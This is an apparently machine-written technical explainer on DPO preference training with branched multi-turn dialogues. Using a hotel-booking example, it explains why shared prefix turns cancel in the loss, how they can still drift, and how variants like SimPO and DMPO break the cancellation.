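# Choosing where to branch a dialogue in preference training, and which turns learn from it

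## What is a branched preference pair, and how does DPO learn from one?

A branched preference pair is two versions of one conversation that are identical up to a certain assistant message and differ from there on, with a label marking one version as better. Developers of chat assistants use these pairs late in training, once a language model can follow instructions, to push it towards the behavior people prefer. The practice grew out of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare pairs of model outputs, a second model called the reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning and trains the language model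 directly on the comparisons. It caught on quickly because it is simple and takes little compute. Lambert's *Direct Alignment Algorithms* lists Llama 3 Instruct, Tülu 3 and Nemotron 4 340B among the models whose developers used DPO or a variant of it.

Most work on DPO deals with one prompt and one reply. A conversation contains several replies, and a label on the whole conversation doesn't show which of them made it better or worse.

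### A conversation that splits at turn 3

A customer asks a hotel chain's support assistant to book a room for Saturday. In turn 1, the assistant asks how many guests are coming and when they will arrive. "Turn" here always means one assistant message, not a user message or tool result. The customer answers that two guests will arrive around midnight. In turn 2, the assistant offers the last double room, and the customer tells it to book the room with the card on file.

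The conversation splits at turn 3. In the chosen version, the assistant points out that the card on file expired last month and asks for another. The customer enters a new number, and the assistant confirms the booking in turn 4. In the rejected version, the assistant submits the expired card, the payment system declines it, and someone else takes the room in the meantime. The assistant apologizes in turn 4.

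The shared prefix is everything before turn 3, which is three user messages and two assistant turns that are the same in both versions. Turn 3 is the branch turn, the first assistant turn where the versions differ. A version's suffix is everything from the branch turn to the end of that version, so each suffix here contains turns 3 and 4 and whatever the customer or the payment system sent between them.

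A real customer experiences only one of these versions. To get the other, a developer goes back to the end of the shared prefix, samples a different turn 3 from the model, and continues the conversation to its end, a process called a rollout. In dialogue work, the customer in a rollout is usually played by a second language model, the simulated user, which is given instructions about who the customer is and what they want. *Dual-Agent Co-Training for Health Coaching via Implicit Adversarial Preference Optimization* (2026) creates training data this way for a health coach, with one model playing the coach and another the client. The dialogue runs in a straight line to a selected coach turn, where the coach model samples several candidate messages. The client model then samples several responses to each, and the tree keeps growing until the dialogues end or reach a depth limit. *MUSIC* (2025),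 which builds conversations for training reward models rather than for DPO, also uses language models for both parts. It deliberately creates the worse version by altering the user's message before the assistant model sees it, so that the reply no longer fits what the user asked.

### What the loss computes

Call the shared prefix $x$, the chosen suffix $y_w$ (for "win") and the rejected suffix $y_l$ (for "lose"). In the single-reply case $x$ is just the prompt and the two $y$'s are two replies to it. For one pair the DPO loss is

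$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \Delta(y_w) - \Delta(y_l), \qquad \Delta(y) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$$

and training minimizes its average over all pairs. Here $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training, with adjustable parameters $\theta$, gives to the text $y$ after $x$. The reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the same model from before DPO began. Subtracting logarithms amounts to dividing probabilities, so $\Delta(y)$ is a log-ratio: positive if training has made the text $y$ more likely than it was and negative if less. The difference $m$ between the two log-ratios is the margin. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a positive constant that the developer sets.

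At the first step, the trained model and the reference model are the same, so the margin is zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69, for every pair. Training then lowers the loss by widening the margin.

The formula looks arbitrary until one sees where it comes from. RLHF looks for the model that earns the highest expected reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty, $\beta$ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the reference model (a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). That problem has an exact solution:

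$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the model: $r(x,y) = \beta\,[\Delta^*(y) + \log Z(x)]$, where $\Delta^*(y)$ is the log-ratio of $y$ with $\pi^*$ in the place of $\pi_\theta$. Rafailov and colleagues then assume, as RLHF commonly does, the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which a labeller prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ with probability $\sigma(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))$. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, but it depends only on $x$, so the subtraction removes it. What remains is $\sigma(\beta m)$, the probability of the label the labeller actually gave, and the loss is minus its logarithm.

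The reference model limits how far training can move the model. Rafailov and colleagues explain that the penalty for moving away from it guards against drifting to text on which the learned reward is no longer accurate, and against collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The reference model also gives each text its own baseline. A long reply has a lower probability than a short one simply because it contains more words, and dividing by the reference probability leaves only the change from training.

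The constant $\beta$ sets how far the model may move from the reference before a pair counts as learned. The margin has to be about $2.2/\beta$ for $\sigma(\beta m)$ to reach 0.9. That is a margin of 22 with $\beta = 0.1$, and 0.44 with $\beta = 5$, the largest value Rafailov and colleagues tried. A larger $\beta$ therefore keeps the model closer to the reference. A margin of 22 multiplies the odds of one text against the other by about 3.5 billion, but spread over two replies of a hundred tokens each (a token is a word or piece of a word), it comes to 0.11 per token.

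The gradient, the direction in which a training step moves the parameters, is easy to read:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,(g_w - g_l)$$

Here $g_w$ is the gradient of the chosen text's log-probability under the model in training, and $g_l$ is the same for the rejected text. Each step makes the chosen text more likely and the rejected text less likely. The factor in front shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already ranks correctly have less and less effect. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting the model can degenerate. However, the loss depends only on the margin, and Lambert notes that in practice DPO often lowers the probability of both texts, lowering the rejected one further.

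### From one reply to a whole conversation

A language model writes one token at a time, and the probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given everything before it (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025, *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization*). Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum. A conversation is more complicated because the transcript also includes the customer's messages and the payment system's response, which the model did not write.

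Xiong, Shi and colleagues (2024), in *Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning*, worked this out for models that solve maths problems with a code interpreter. The probability of a whole transcript is a product of the model's own turns and the outside messages. The outside messages have the same probability under the trained model's transcript as under the reference model's, because neither model produces them, so they drop out of every log-ratio. In code, the training program masks those tokens: the model reads them as context, and the loss skips them. For a conversation with turns $1$ to $T$, this leaves

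$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(\text{conversation})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{conversation})} = \sum_{t=1}^{T}\ \sum_{i}\ \log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,<i})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_{t,i} \mid h_t, a_{t,<i})}$$

where $a_{t,i}$ is the $i$-th token of turn $t$, $a_{t,<i}$ stands for the tokens before it in the same turn, and $h_t$ is everything in the conversation before that turn. A conversation's log-ratio is a sum over its assistant tokens, and one can group the sum by turns.

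Xiong and colleagues show that the summed loss is correct when the reply is determined by the model's message, as the result of running a program is determined by the program. People also use this loss for dialogue, where it is biased because a person or a simulated user might answer the same message in several ways. The bias grows with how much the replies vary.

In the hotel example, suppose that after some training the chosen version's log-ratios are +3 for turn 3 and +1 for turn 4, and the rejected version's are −5 and −2. Turns 1 and 2 add the same amount to both versions and cancel, so the margin is 4 − (−7) = 11. With $\beta = 0.1$ the loss is $-\log\sigma(1.1)$, about 0.29. The loss would be the same if the whole margin of 11 came from the wording of the apology in turn 4.

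### Two common shapes of data

In the simplest multi-turn pairs, only the last reply differs. Anthropic's 2022 helpful-harmless dataset, which later preference training has often used, has this form. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe how they collected it in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. A crowdworker chats with a model, and at each model turn the interface shows two candidate replies. The worker picks one, and the conversation continues from it. Each choice is one comparison, and a conversation typically yields about four. *Constitutional AI* (2022), a later Anthropic paper, describes each sample as a prompt and a pair of responses with a label. Rafailov and colleagues, who trained on the data, describe 170,000 dialogues that each end in a pair of responses. Bai and colleagues count 162,000 comparisons across their three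 collection rounds, so each of these dialogues is presumably one comparison, and the same chat appears several times with a longer prefix each time.

In such a dataset, the hotel conversation would become a pair that stops at turn 3. After the shared prefix, one side would have the message asking for a new card and the other would have the attempt to charge the old one. Turn 4 of whichever version the worker continued would be compared in a separate pair.

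This dataset's labels are noisy, and Anthropic's researchers and the crowdworkers agreed only about 63% of the time. In the harmlessness half, workers tried to provoke the model and continued each conversation with the more harmful reply, so the shared prefixes contain many replies that training should discourage. Bai and colleagues believe this made it harder to train one model to be both helpful and harmless, and they advise others to let conversations move in the better direction.

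Recent models also follow the last-reply pattern. *EngGPT2* (2026) splits a conversation with $n$ assistant messages into $n$ samples for APO, a variant of DPO, and each sample includes the full history up to its reply. In *Olmo 3* (2025), multi-turn pairs differ only in the last turn, because the ranking becomes ambiguous when several turns differ.

In pairs of the other shape, the conversations split earlier and then continue separately, like the two hotel conversations. *SDPO* (Ma, Kong and colleagues, 2025) builds such pairs for negotiation and other social dialogues by taking a conversation that went badly, going back to a faulty turn and sampling complete new endings from there. *BranPO* (2026) uses the same structure in reinforcement learning for tool-using agents, and an appendix rewrites its update on a good and a bad suffix as a DPO-style loss conditional on the shared prefix. In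 the extreme case, the two conversations share only the opening prompt, so turn 1 is the branch turn.

Horst, Mazzaccara and colleagues (2025), in *Playpen*, tried both extremes on dialogue games such as Taboo, where one player describes a word and the other guesses it. One dataset paired each turn of a successful game with a worse alternative after the same history (about 86,000 pairs), and the other paired whole games, won against lost, from the same start (about 10,000). The score multiplies how often a model completes a game within the rules by how well it plays. On games outside the training set, a 70-billion-parameter Llama model scored 54.4 before DPO, 50.7 after the single-turn pairs and 45.5 after the whole-game pairs. An 8-billion-parameter one scored 22.5, 21.0 and 19.5. The single-turn pairs did better, but there were about eight times as many of them and both kinds left the models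 worse than before, so this is weak evidence for either shape.

### Which turn lost the booking?

The rejected hotel conversation ended without a room. The assistant's most obvious mistake was charging an expired card in turn 3. It also could have noticed the expired card in turn 2, before promising the last room, and looked for a room elsewhere in turn 4. Turn 1 seems fine. Credit assignment means working out which turns caused a good or bad outcome, so that training changes only those turns.

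A label on the whole conversation tells us very little about which turns were good or bad. Ma and colleagues complain that pairs of complete sessions treat every turn of the losing session as bad, even the sound ones. Horst and colleagues concede that their single-turn pairs assume every turn of a successful game was good. Ma and colleagues also point out that when two sessions start from scratch, one may score better because the other party behaved differently. For example, an assistant that never checked for a new card can still succeed if the customer happens to mention it.

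Xiong and colleagues describe a way to score a single step in a maths problem by sampling several continuations from that step and taking the share that reach the right answer. In the booking dialogue, suppose that eight in ten rollouts end in a booking when they start after turn 2, but only one in ten do when they start after turn 3, the attempt to charge the old card. Turn 3 then accounts for most of the drop in the success rate. This takes ten simulated conversations for every turn examined.

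Branching serves the same purpose with less work and less precision. Both versions contain the same turns 1 and 2, so those turns cannot be why only one version ended in a booking. The developer still has to choose where to branch and the trained span, meaning how much of the suffix the loss includes. The branch can be at the first error, at a random turn, or at a turn where the model is unsure what to write. Branching at turn 3 and training on that turn alone teaches the assistant to check the card but nothing about apologies. Branching at turn 1 and training on all four turns gives each turn a share of the label, whether or not it affected the outcome.

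## Why do the shared turns get no direct learning signal?

The two hotel conversations share turns 1 and 2, so the terms for those turns cancel when DPO subtracts one conversation's log-ratio from the other's. A pair that splits at turn 3 therefore gives the shared turns no direct learning signal, however good or bad they were. The model's behavior on those turns can still change, because training updates the weights that produce them.

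### The derivation

Call the branch turn $b$, and write $\delta_t$ for the log-ratio of turn $t$. The log-ratio of a whole conversation is the sum of its $\delta_t$. Split that sum at the branch turn, for the chosen version ($w$) and the rejected version ($l$):

$$\Delta^w = \sum_{t<b}\delta_t^w + \sum_{t=b}^{T_w}\delta_t^w, \qquad \Delta^l = \sum_{t<b}\delta_t^l + \sum_{t=b}^{T_l}\delta_t^l$$

Here $T_w$ and $T_l$ are the numbers of turns in the two versions, which may differ.

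Take any turn before $b$. Its tokens are the same in both versions, and so is everything that precedes them. A language model computes the probability of a token from the earlier text only, so nothing that happens at turn 3 can alter the probability of turn 1. The trained model gives the turn the same probability in both versions, and so does the reference model, which means that $\delta_t^w = \delta_t^l$ for every $t<b$. Write $P$ for the sum of these shared log-ratios. The margin is then

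$$m = \Big(P + \sum_{t=b}^{T_w}\delta_t^w\Big) - \Big(P + \sum_{t=b}^{T_l}\delta_t^l\Big) = \sum_{t=b}^{T_w}\delta_t^w - \sum_{t=b}^{T_l}\delta_t^l$$

The trained model enters the loss only through $m$, so $P$ has no effect on the loss. In the gradient, each shared turn appears twice, once with a plus sign from the chosen version and once with a minus sign from the rejected one. What remains is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\Big[\sum_{t=b}^{T_w}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^w \mid h_t^w) - \sum_{t=b}^{T_l}\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t^l \mid h_t^l)\Big]$$

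where $a_t$ is the text of turn $t$ and $h_t$ everything before it. Nothing in this argument depends on the values of the parameters, so it holds at the last training step as well as the first.

Suppose that some way into training, with $\beta = 0.1$, the log-ratios in the hotel pair are these:

| Turn | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | +0.4 | +0.4 | 0 |
| 2 (shared) | −0.1 | −0.1 | 0 |
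| 3 (branch turn) | +0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |
| 4 | +0.2 | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Sum | +1.1 | +0.1 | +1.0 |

The margin is 1.0 and the loss is $-\log\sigma(0.1)$, about 0.644. Without the first two rows, the sums are 0.8 and −0.2, and the margin is still 1.0. Raising turn 1's log-ratio from +0.4 to +5 would make that reply about a hundred times more likely than before. The sums would become 5.7 and 4.7, but the margin and the loss would stay the same. Adding 0.1 to the log-ratio of the chosen turn 3, however, raises the margin to 1.1 and lowers the loss to 0.640.

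The factor in front of the gradient is $0.1 \times \sigma(-0.1)$, about 0.0475. From the split onwards, every chosen token gets an upward push and every rejected token a downward push with this same weight, regardless of the token's importance. *Masking Frequent Tokens Sharpens Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) calls this uniform treatment the "isotropic scaling assumption". Each token in turns 1 and 2 gets both pushes, which cancel out.

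Reinforcement learning on branched rollouts also gives the shared prefix no direct learning signal. *BRIAR* (2026), which trains models on trees of reasoning steps, proves that the log-probabilities of tokens before a branching point contribute nothing to the update, a result it calls prefix gradient invariance. This holds by construction because its objective sums only over the tokens after the branching point. Even if the objective included the prefix in every branch, the prefix terms would cancel on the first update, before the algorithm starts clipping large changes, because the advantages (scores for how much better each continuation did than its siblings) sum to zero at every branching point. With two branches weighted +1 and −1, this cancellation is DPO's subtraction. The *BranPO* update on such a pair also matches the DPO gradient, up to a scaling factor and a separate penalty for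 moving away from the reference model.

### Turn 1 can change without a signal

"No signal" means that the gradient has no term that raises or lowers the probability of the shared replies. Ordinary supervised training on the chosen hotel conversation would make all four turns more likely, but the DPO pair doesn't do this for turns 1 and 2. If turn 2 was a mistake, because the assistant should have checked the card before promising the room, this pair doesn't discourage it. Likewise, DPO training on Anthropic's harmlessness data doesn't discourage the harmful replies that crowdworkers left in the prefixes.

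In *TAB-PO*, Fodeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) treat this as a defect. They train models to extract structured records from text, where the chosen and rejected outputs are often nearly identical. If the model is unsure of a correct token before the first difference, DPO leaves it unsure, so they add a term to the loss to compensate.

The reference model doesn't protect the shared turns either. Its terms for the prefix cancel along with the trained model's, so the loss contains no penalty for moving turn 1 away from where it began. And turn 1 can move, because one set of weights produces every turn. A step that changes the weights to improve turn 3 changes the model's predictions everywhere, to some extent. For a small step with learning rate $\eta$, the change in the log-probability of turn 1 is approximately

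$$\Delta\log\pi_\theta(a_1\mid h_1) \approx \eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-\beta m)\,\big\langle \nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_1\mid h_1),\ g_w - g_l\big\rangle$$

where $g_w$ and $g_l$ are now the gradients for the chosen and rejected suffixes. The angle brackets stand for an inner product, which is positive when the two gradients point in similar directions and zero when they have nothing in common. If the change of weights that favors the chosen suffix also happens to favor turn 1, turn 1 becomes more likely.

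*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) uses this expansion to show how training on the chosen text changes the probability of the rejected text, and vice versa. The same mathematics applies to turn 1. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026), a paper on models that refuse harmless requests, gives a general version, originally from Ren and Sutherland, in which the change in a prediction is the product of three factors: the push from the loss on the trained input, a kernel that measures how strongly the shared parameters connect the two inputs, and a conversion from the model's raw scores to log-probabilities. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) extends the formula to whole sequences and distinguishes the "updating" sample, which the model trains on, from the "observing" sample, where the effect is measured. In a branched pair, the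 suffixes are the updating samples and an early turn is an observing sample.

In a toy model, the assistant either asks the customer a question or acts at once, and it asks with probability $\sigma(c+\theta)$. The number $c$ is fixed for each context, and $\theta$ is a single trainable parameter that all contexts share and that starts at 0. At turn 1, $c=0$ and the assistant asks half the time. At turn 3, $c=-1$ and it asks 27% of the time. Asking is the preferred response in the turn-3 pair, so every training step raises $\theta$. When $\theta$ reaches 1, the assistant asks half the time at turn 3, and the margin is exactly 1.0, as in the table above. It now also asks 73% of the time at turn 1, although no label concerned that turn, and the log-ratio of a question there has risen from 0 to +0.38.

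Drift of this kind could account for the +0.4 and −0.1 in the table. All log-ratios are zero when training begins, so if every pair in the dataset branched at turn 3, only drift could have changed the log-ratios of turns 1 and 2. In that case, drift made the first reply about 1.5 times as likely as it was before training and the second about 10% less likely.

That can help or hurt. An assistant that has learned to ask for a new card may also ask more useful questions at the start, or it may ask how many guests are coming after the customer has already said so. The loss is 0.644 either way, so a developer who watches only the training loss will not notice the difference. It is easy to check directly. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) follows a model through training by recording its confidence in a few selected replies, since nobody can track all possible ones, and the selection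 could also include typical first turns.

Now suppose the toy model has a separate parameter for each context, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_3$. Training raises $\theta_3$ and never changes $\theta_1$, so the assistant still asks half the time at turn 1. The model works like a lookup table with an independent entry for each context. Yuan and colleagues prove a result of this type. They show that if the model's scores at each position are free variables, one DPO step leaves the log-probability of every token before the first difference unchanged to first order. A neural network reuses what it learned from similar conversations, which lets it handle new ones but also causes drift.

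### The prefix's internal representations change too

In a transformer, the type of network behind current language models, each token uses information from earlier tokens through attention. Each earlier token has a key, which determines how much attention it gets, and a value, which is the information it passes on. The probability of turn 3 therefore depends on the keys and values of turns 1 and 2 and of the customer's messages, so the gradient flows back into the computation of those keys and values. *PrefixFlow* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) states that in reinforcement learning, even when the loss covers only the suffix, the parameters that compute the prefix's keys and values, and everything below them, still receive nonzero gradients.

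*Prefix Grouper* (Liu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) shows that when the loss depends only on the response, its derivative with respect to the prefix's final hidden states (the vectors from which the model predicts the next token) is zero, so the prefix gets no direct learning signal. It does get an indirect one, since the derivative with respect to its keys and values isn't zero, because the response attends to them.

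These indirect gradients do not cancel between the two versions, because the message about the expired card and the attempt to charge it use the prefix in different ways. In the hotel example, training might strengthen the way the network represents the stored card's expiry date, so that later turns can use it. The same layers also produce turns 1 and 2, so masking the prefix tokens in the loss does not freeze the model's behavior on those turns. The drift formula already includes this effect in the gradients of the two suffixes, so it needs no extra term. How much the early turns change has to be measured, because the formula does not determine it.

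### The signal starts at the first differing token

The branch turn is the first turn that differs, but its two versions may begin with the same words. Suppose the chosen turn 3 is "Thanks. The card on file expired last month, so could you give me another?" and the rejected one is "Thanks. The card on file will work, and I'm booking the room now." The words "Thanks. The card on file" have the same context in both versions, so they cancel like the rest of the prefix. The signal starts at "expired" and "will". Similarly, if an assistant reasons at length before it acts and the two versions differ only in the action, the reasoning gets no direct signal, even though it belongs to the branch turn.

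Fodeh and colleagues give the exact rule. The terms cancel at every position before the first one where the tokens differ or one text ends. The second case arises when the shorter reply matches the opening of the longer one. The shorter reply then has an end marker where the longer one has another word, and the signal starts there.

Identical text after the split need not cancel. Both hotel conversations might close with "Is there anything else I can help you with?", once after a confirmed booking and once after a lost room. The model gives the sentence a different probability in each context, so the two log-ratios and their gradients differ. Fodeh and colleagues point out that the same applies to brackets and field names after the first difference in structured records. Only about 20% of the output tokens in one of their datasets and 13% in the other decide whether a record is correct. The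 update also falls on the remaining tokens, an effect they call gradient dilution.

Yuan and colleagues tested what this leftover does by training GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, to label the sentiment of short statements. In the simplest format, the chosen reply was "Positive" or "Negative" and the rejected reply was the opposite word. In other formats, both replies ended with the same words, such as "sentiment" or "sentiment based on my judgement". DPO raised the log-probability of the chosen reply only in the one-word format. With a shared ending, that log-probability fell, and it fell further when the ending was longer. For some of the shared words, the gradients from the two replies pointed in almost the same direction, so they mostly but not completely cancelled.

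To explain why the chosen reply loses from its own ending, Yuan and colleagues assume that the shared ending is more likely after the chosen word than after the rejected one. The push on a token is smaller when the token is already likely, so the upward push in the chosen context is smaller than the downward push in the rejected context. The two contexts are so similar that the downward push carries over to the chosen one, and the chosen ending loses probability on balance. This is the same kind of drift as at turn 1, but between the two suffixes. The experiment used a tiny model on an artificial task, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

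*TD-DPO* (2026) studies the problem in dialogues for autism intervention. It warns that ordinary DPO can direct gradients to irrelevant tokens and disrupt "well-formed shared context", and it gives shared and differing tokens separate weights. The derivation shows that tokens before the first difference get no direct push, so any disruption there must come from drift. A direct push, drift or both can disrupt shared tokens after the first difference.

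### Prompt or reply, the loss is the same

A developer can give a branched pair to the training program with the customer's first message as the prompt and the two full conversations as the replies, or with everything before turn 3 as the prompt and only the suffixes as the replies. In the worked example, the first way compares 1.1 with 0.1 and the second compares 0.8 with −0.2. Both have a margin of 1.0, the same loss and the same gradient.

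Xiong and colleagues contrast two approaches: comparing whole trajectories, and comparing only the next step after a fixed prompt that already contains some steps. Under the summed loss, both give the same result for a pair whose versions differ only in their last turn. The social-dialogue method of Ma and colleagues uses the second approach, computing the loss from the faulty turn onward and treating the earlier conversation as given.

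Some developers explicitly mask the shared prefix. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) builds DPO pairs from trees of reasoning steps and sets the loss mask to zero for the tokens that both versions share at the start, to keep them from contributing to the gradient. With a summed loss these tokens contribute nothing anyway, so the mask is redundant. It matters for losses that treat the two sides unequally, for instance by dividing each side by its own length.

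The equivalence also saves computing time. Ordinary DPO programs run the model on two full sequences per pair, so they process the shared prefix twice. *Accelerating Direct Preference Optimization with Prefix Sharing* (Wang and Hegde, 2024) puts the prefix, the chosen reply and the rejected reply into one sequence, so the model processes the prefix only once. To keep the result the same, a custom attention mask stops the rejected reply from attending to the chosen one before it, and the position numbers of each reply continue directly from the prefix. Both replies can still attend to the prefix, and gradients from both flow back into it.

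For a prefix of $p$ tokens and replies of $c$ tokens each, the sequence shrinks from $2(p+c)$ to $p+2c$. If time grew in proportion to length, training would be $2(p+c)/(p+2c)$ times as fast. That is 1.33 when the prefix is as long as one reply, and it approaches 2 as the prefix grows. Wang and Hegde measured the actual gains on eight H100 processors, using six datasets:

| Dataset | Median length (tokens) | Prefix length ÷ reply length | Speed-up | Speed-up with packing |
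|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capybara (multi-turn chat) | 1,160 | 1.59 | 1.42× | 1.34× |
| HH-RLHF (multi-turn chat) | 186 | 2.15 | 1.07× | 1.41× |
| MetaMath-DPO (maths) | 872 | 3.91 | 1.38× | 1.57× |
| TLDR (summarization) | 416 | 11.14 | 1.12× | 1.35× |
| Tulu-Helpsteer (single-turn chat) | 775 | 6.34 | 1.47× | 1.48× |
| UltraFeedback (single-turn chat) | 409 | 0.42 | 1.11× | 1.17× |

The baseline is FlashAttention-3, a fast standard implementation of attention that can't handle the custom mask. Packing fills each training sequence with several examples, and it helps most where examples are short, as in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's helpful-harmless data. In the last column, both sides of the comparison use packing.

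Prefix sharing and packing did not reduce model quality. After DPO on UltraFeedback, models trained with them scored between 7.0 and 7.4 on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, compared with 7.0 to 7.2 for models trained with the ordinary format and 6.4 for the starting model. In branched dialogue, prefix sharing saves more computation when the split comes late, because the shared prefix is longer. If the split is at turn 1, only the opening message is shared.

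The *Yi-Lightning Technical Report* (2024) describes a related shortcut for DPO, in which the program processes the chosen samples first and reuses the stored keys and values of the shared context for the rejected ones. Such reuse is routine when a model only generates text, but training needs more care because the prefix has to receive its gradients. Li and colleagues solve this for reinforcement learning, where many rollouts may start from one prefix. Their system runs the prefix forward once, trains the suffixes separately while summing their gradients with respect to the prefix's keys and values, and then runs the prefix backward once on the total. The result matches ordinary training within rounding error. The method made reinforcement learning 1.9 times as fast overall on a task with long retrieved documents.

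### The other cancellation in DPO

The normalizing constant $Z(x)$, also known as the partition function, cancels too, but it does so when the loss is derived from the reward, before the shared turns cancel within the loss itself. Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, show that $Z$ doesn't cancel over several turns, because each state of the conversation has its own constant and the two versions are in different states after the split. They replace the usual penalty with one on how often the model visits each state and action, which makes $Z$ a single constant, and then normalize for length so that it cancels between conversations of unequal length. Ma and colleagues instead compare segments with equal numbers of turns. These repairs concern whether minimizing the loss optimizes the intended reward. The summed loss may be a poor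 stand-in for that reward in a dialogue with an unpredictable customer, but turns 1 and 2 still cancel in it. The repaired loss of Shi and colleagues, however, weights each turn by a factor that depends on the length of the whole conversation, so shared turns can stay in the margin when one version runs longer than the other.

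## When does the cancellation fail?

The shared turns cancel in the DPO loss because each of their tokens follows the same history and has equal weight on both sides of a subtraction. Several variants of DPO weight the two sides unequally or score each side separately, which can raise or lower the probability of a shared reply for reasons unrelated to its quality. Mistakes in preparing the data can have the same effect under the ordinary loss.

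Most of these failures disappear if the shared prefix goes into the prompt, which the loss excludes, but developers don't always put it there. In the Hugging Face forum thread *ORPO/DPO dataset clarification*, qxakshat asked how to build a preference dataset and was told that people usually take the first message as the prompt and leave the others in the chosen and rejected texts. In the hotel example, that leaves turns 1 and 2 in both texts.

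### Scores averaged over length

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, divide each reply's log-probability by its number of tokens, $|y|$, so that long replies aren't at a disadvantage. They also drop the reference model and require the chosen score to beat the rejected one by a fixed target $c$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x) - \frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x) - c\Big)$$

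Suppose turns 1 and 2 of the hotel conversation have 200 tokens, the chosen suffix has 50 and the rejected suffix has 100. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) gives the gradient, in which the pushes on the two sides differ only in sign and in the factor $1/|y|$. A shared token therefore gets an upward push of 1/250 and a downward push of 1/300. The net upward push of 1/1500 raises the probability of the shared text only because the chosen version is shorter. If the chosen version were longer, the shared text would lose probability.

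Each token in the chosen suffix gets a weight of 1/250, six times that of a shared token. But there are four times as many shared tokens, so their total weight is two thirds of the chosen suffix's. Training would make a wrong promise in turn 2 more likely just because the good ending was short.

The better fix is to move the shared turns into the prompt and count only suffix tokens in $|y|$. Going back to summed scores is less attractive because Meng and colleagues found that without the averaging, SimPO drifts towards longer but worse text. Moving the shared turns also makes the loss act more strongly on the suffixes, since each chosen token is weighted 1/50 instead of 1/250 and each rejected token 1/100 instead of 1/300. Values of $\beta$ and $c$ tuned on the old format may therefore not suit the new one.

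### Weights that depend on the number of turns

DMPO, the multi-turn loss of Shi and colleagues, weights turns rather than tokens. With turns counted from 1, turn $t$ of a conversation with $T$ turns gets the weight

$$\phi(t,T) = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}\,(1-\gamma^{T-t+1})}{1-\gamma^{T}} = \frac{\gamma^{t-1}-\gamma^{T}}{1-\gamma^{T}}$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1. Early turns get more weight than late ones, and Shi and colleagues credit this with reducing the influence of noisy text late in the losing conversations.

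Suppose the rejected hotel conversation runs to six turns because the customer complains, while the chosen one still has four. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights are:

| Turn | Chosen (4 turns) | Rejected (6 turns) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (shared) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |
| 2 (shared) | 0.709 | 0.787 | −0.077 |
| 3 (branch turn) | 0.448 | 0.594 | (different text) |

The weight on turn 1 cancels, but turn 2 keeps a weight of −0.077, so training makes turn 2 less likely. That weight is about a sixth the size of the one on the chosen version of turn 3. If the split came one turn later, the shared turn 3 would keep a weight of −0.147. Under SimPO, by contrast, a shorter chosen version makes the shared text more likely.

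Ma and colleagues, who dispute the derivation of DMPO, print the weight without the factor $\gamma^{t-1}$. In their version, the weights on turn 2 are 0.788 and 0.874, which also push that turn down.

The leftover depends on $\gamma$. For turn 2, it shrinks to −0.025 at $\gamma = 0.5$ and approaches −0.083 as $\gamma$ approaches 1. Shi and colleagues tuned $\gamma$ between 0.1 and 0.99 on a simulated shopping site. Small values worked best when the losing conversations were noisy, and larger values worked best when they were clean. The settings that work best with carefully prepared data therefore tend to leave more weight on the shared turns.

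This probably did little harm in their own experiments, which paired an expert's attempt at a task with the model's attempt from the same starting point. Such pairs share turns only if the model happens to repeat the expert's opening. *LiteCoder-Terminal* (2026), which trains agents to work in a command-line terminal, also applies DMPO to whole attempts from the same environment. The problem arises when a developer applies this loss from work on tool-using agents to dialogues that split at turn 3 or later. Counting turns from the branch turn fixes this, because the shared prefix becomes part of the starting state and the branch turn has a weight of 1 in both versions.

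### Losses that score one text at a time

Some losses add a term that trains the model to imitate the chosen text, as ordinary supervised training does. The rejected text has no matching term, so nothing cancels the imitation term's upward push on the shared turns. With the same token counts as before, an imitation term averaged over the 250 tokens of the chosen version puts four fifths of its weight on turns 1 and 2. If the term is summed instead, every shared token gets the full weight $\lambda$, while DPO's comparison gives a suffix token at most $\beta$. With $\lambda = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, imitating the whole chosen conversation would overwhelm the comparison.

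Meng and colleagues list the formulas for SimPO and eight other losses. The table shows how each loss affects shared turns that remain in the replies.

| Loss | How it compares the versions | Imitation term | Do shared turns cancel? |
|---|---|---|---|
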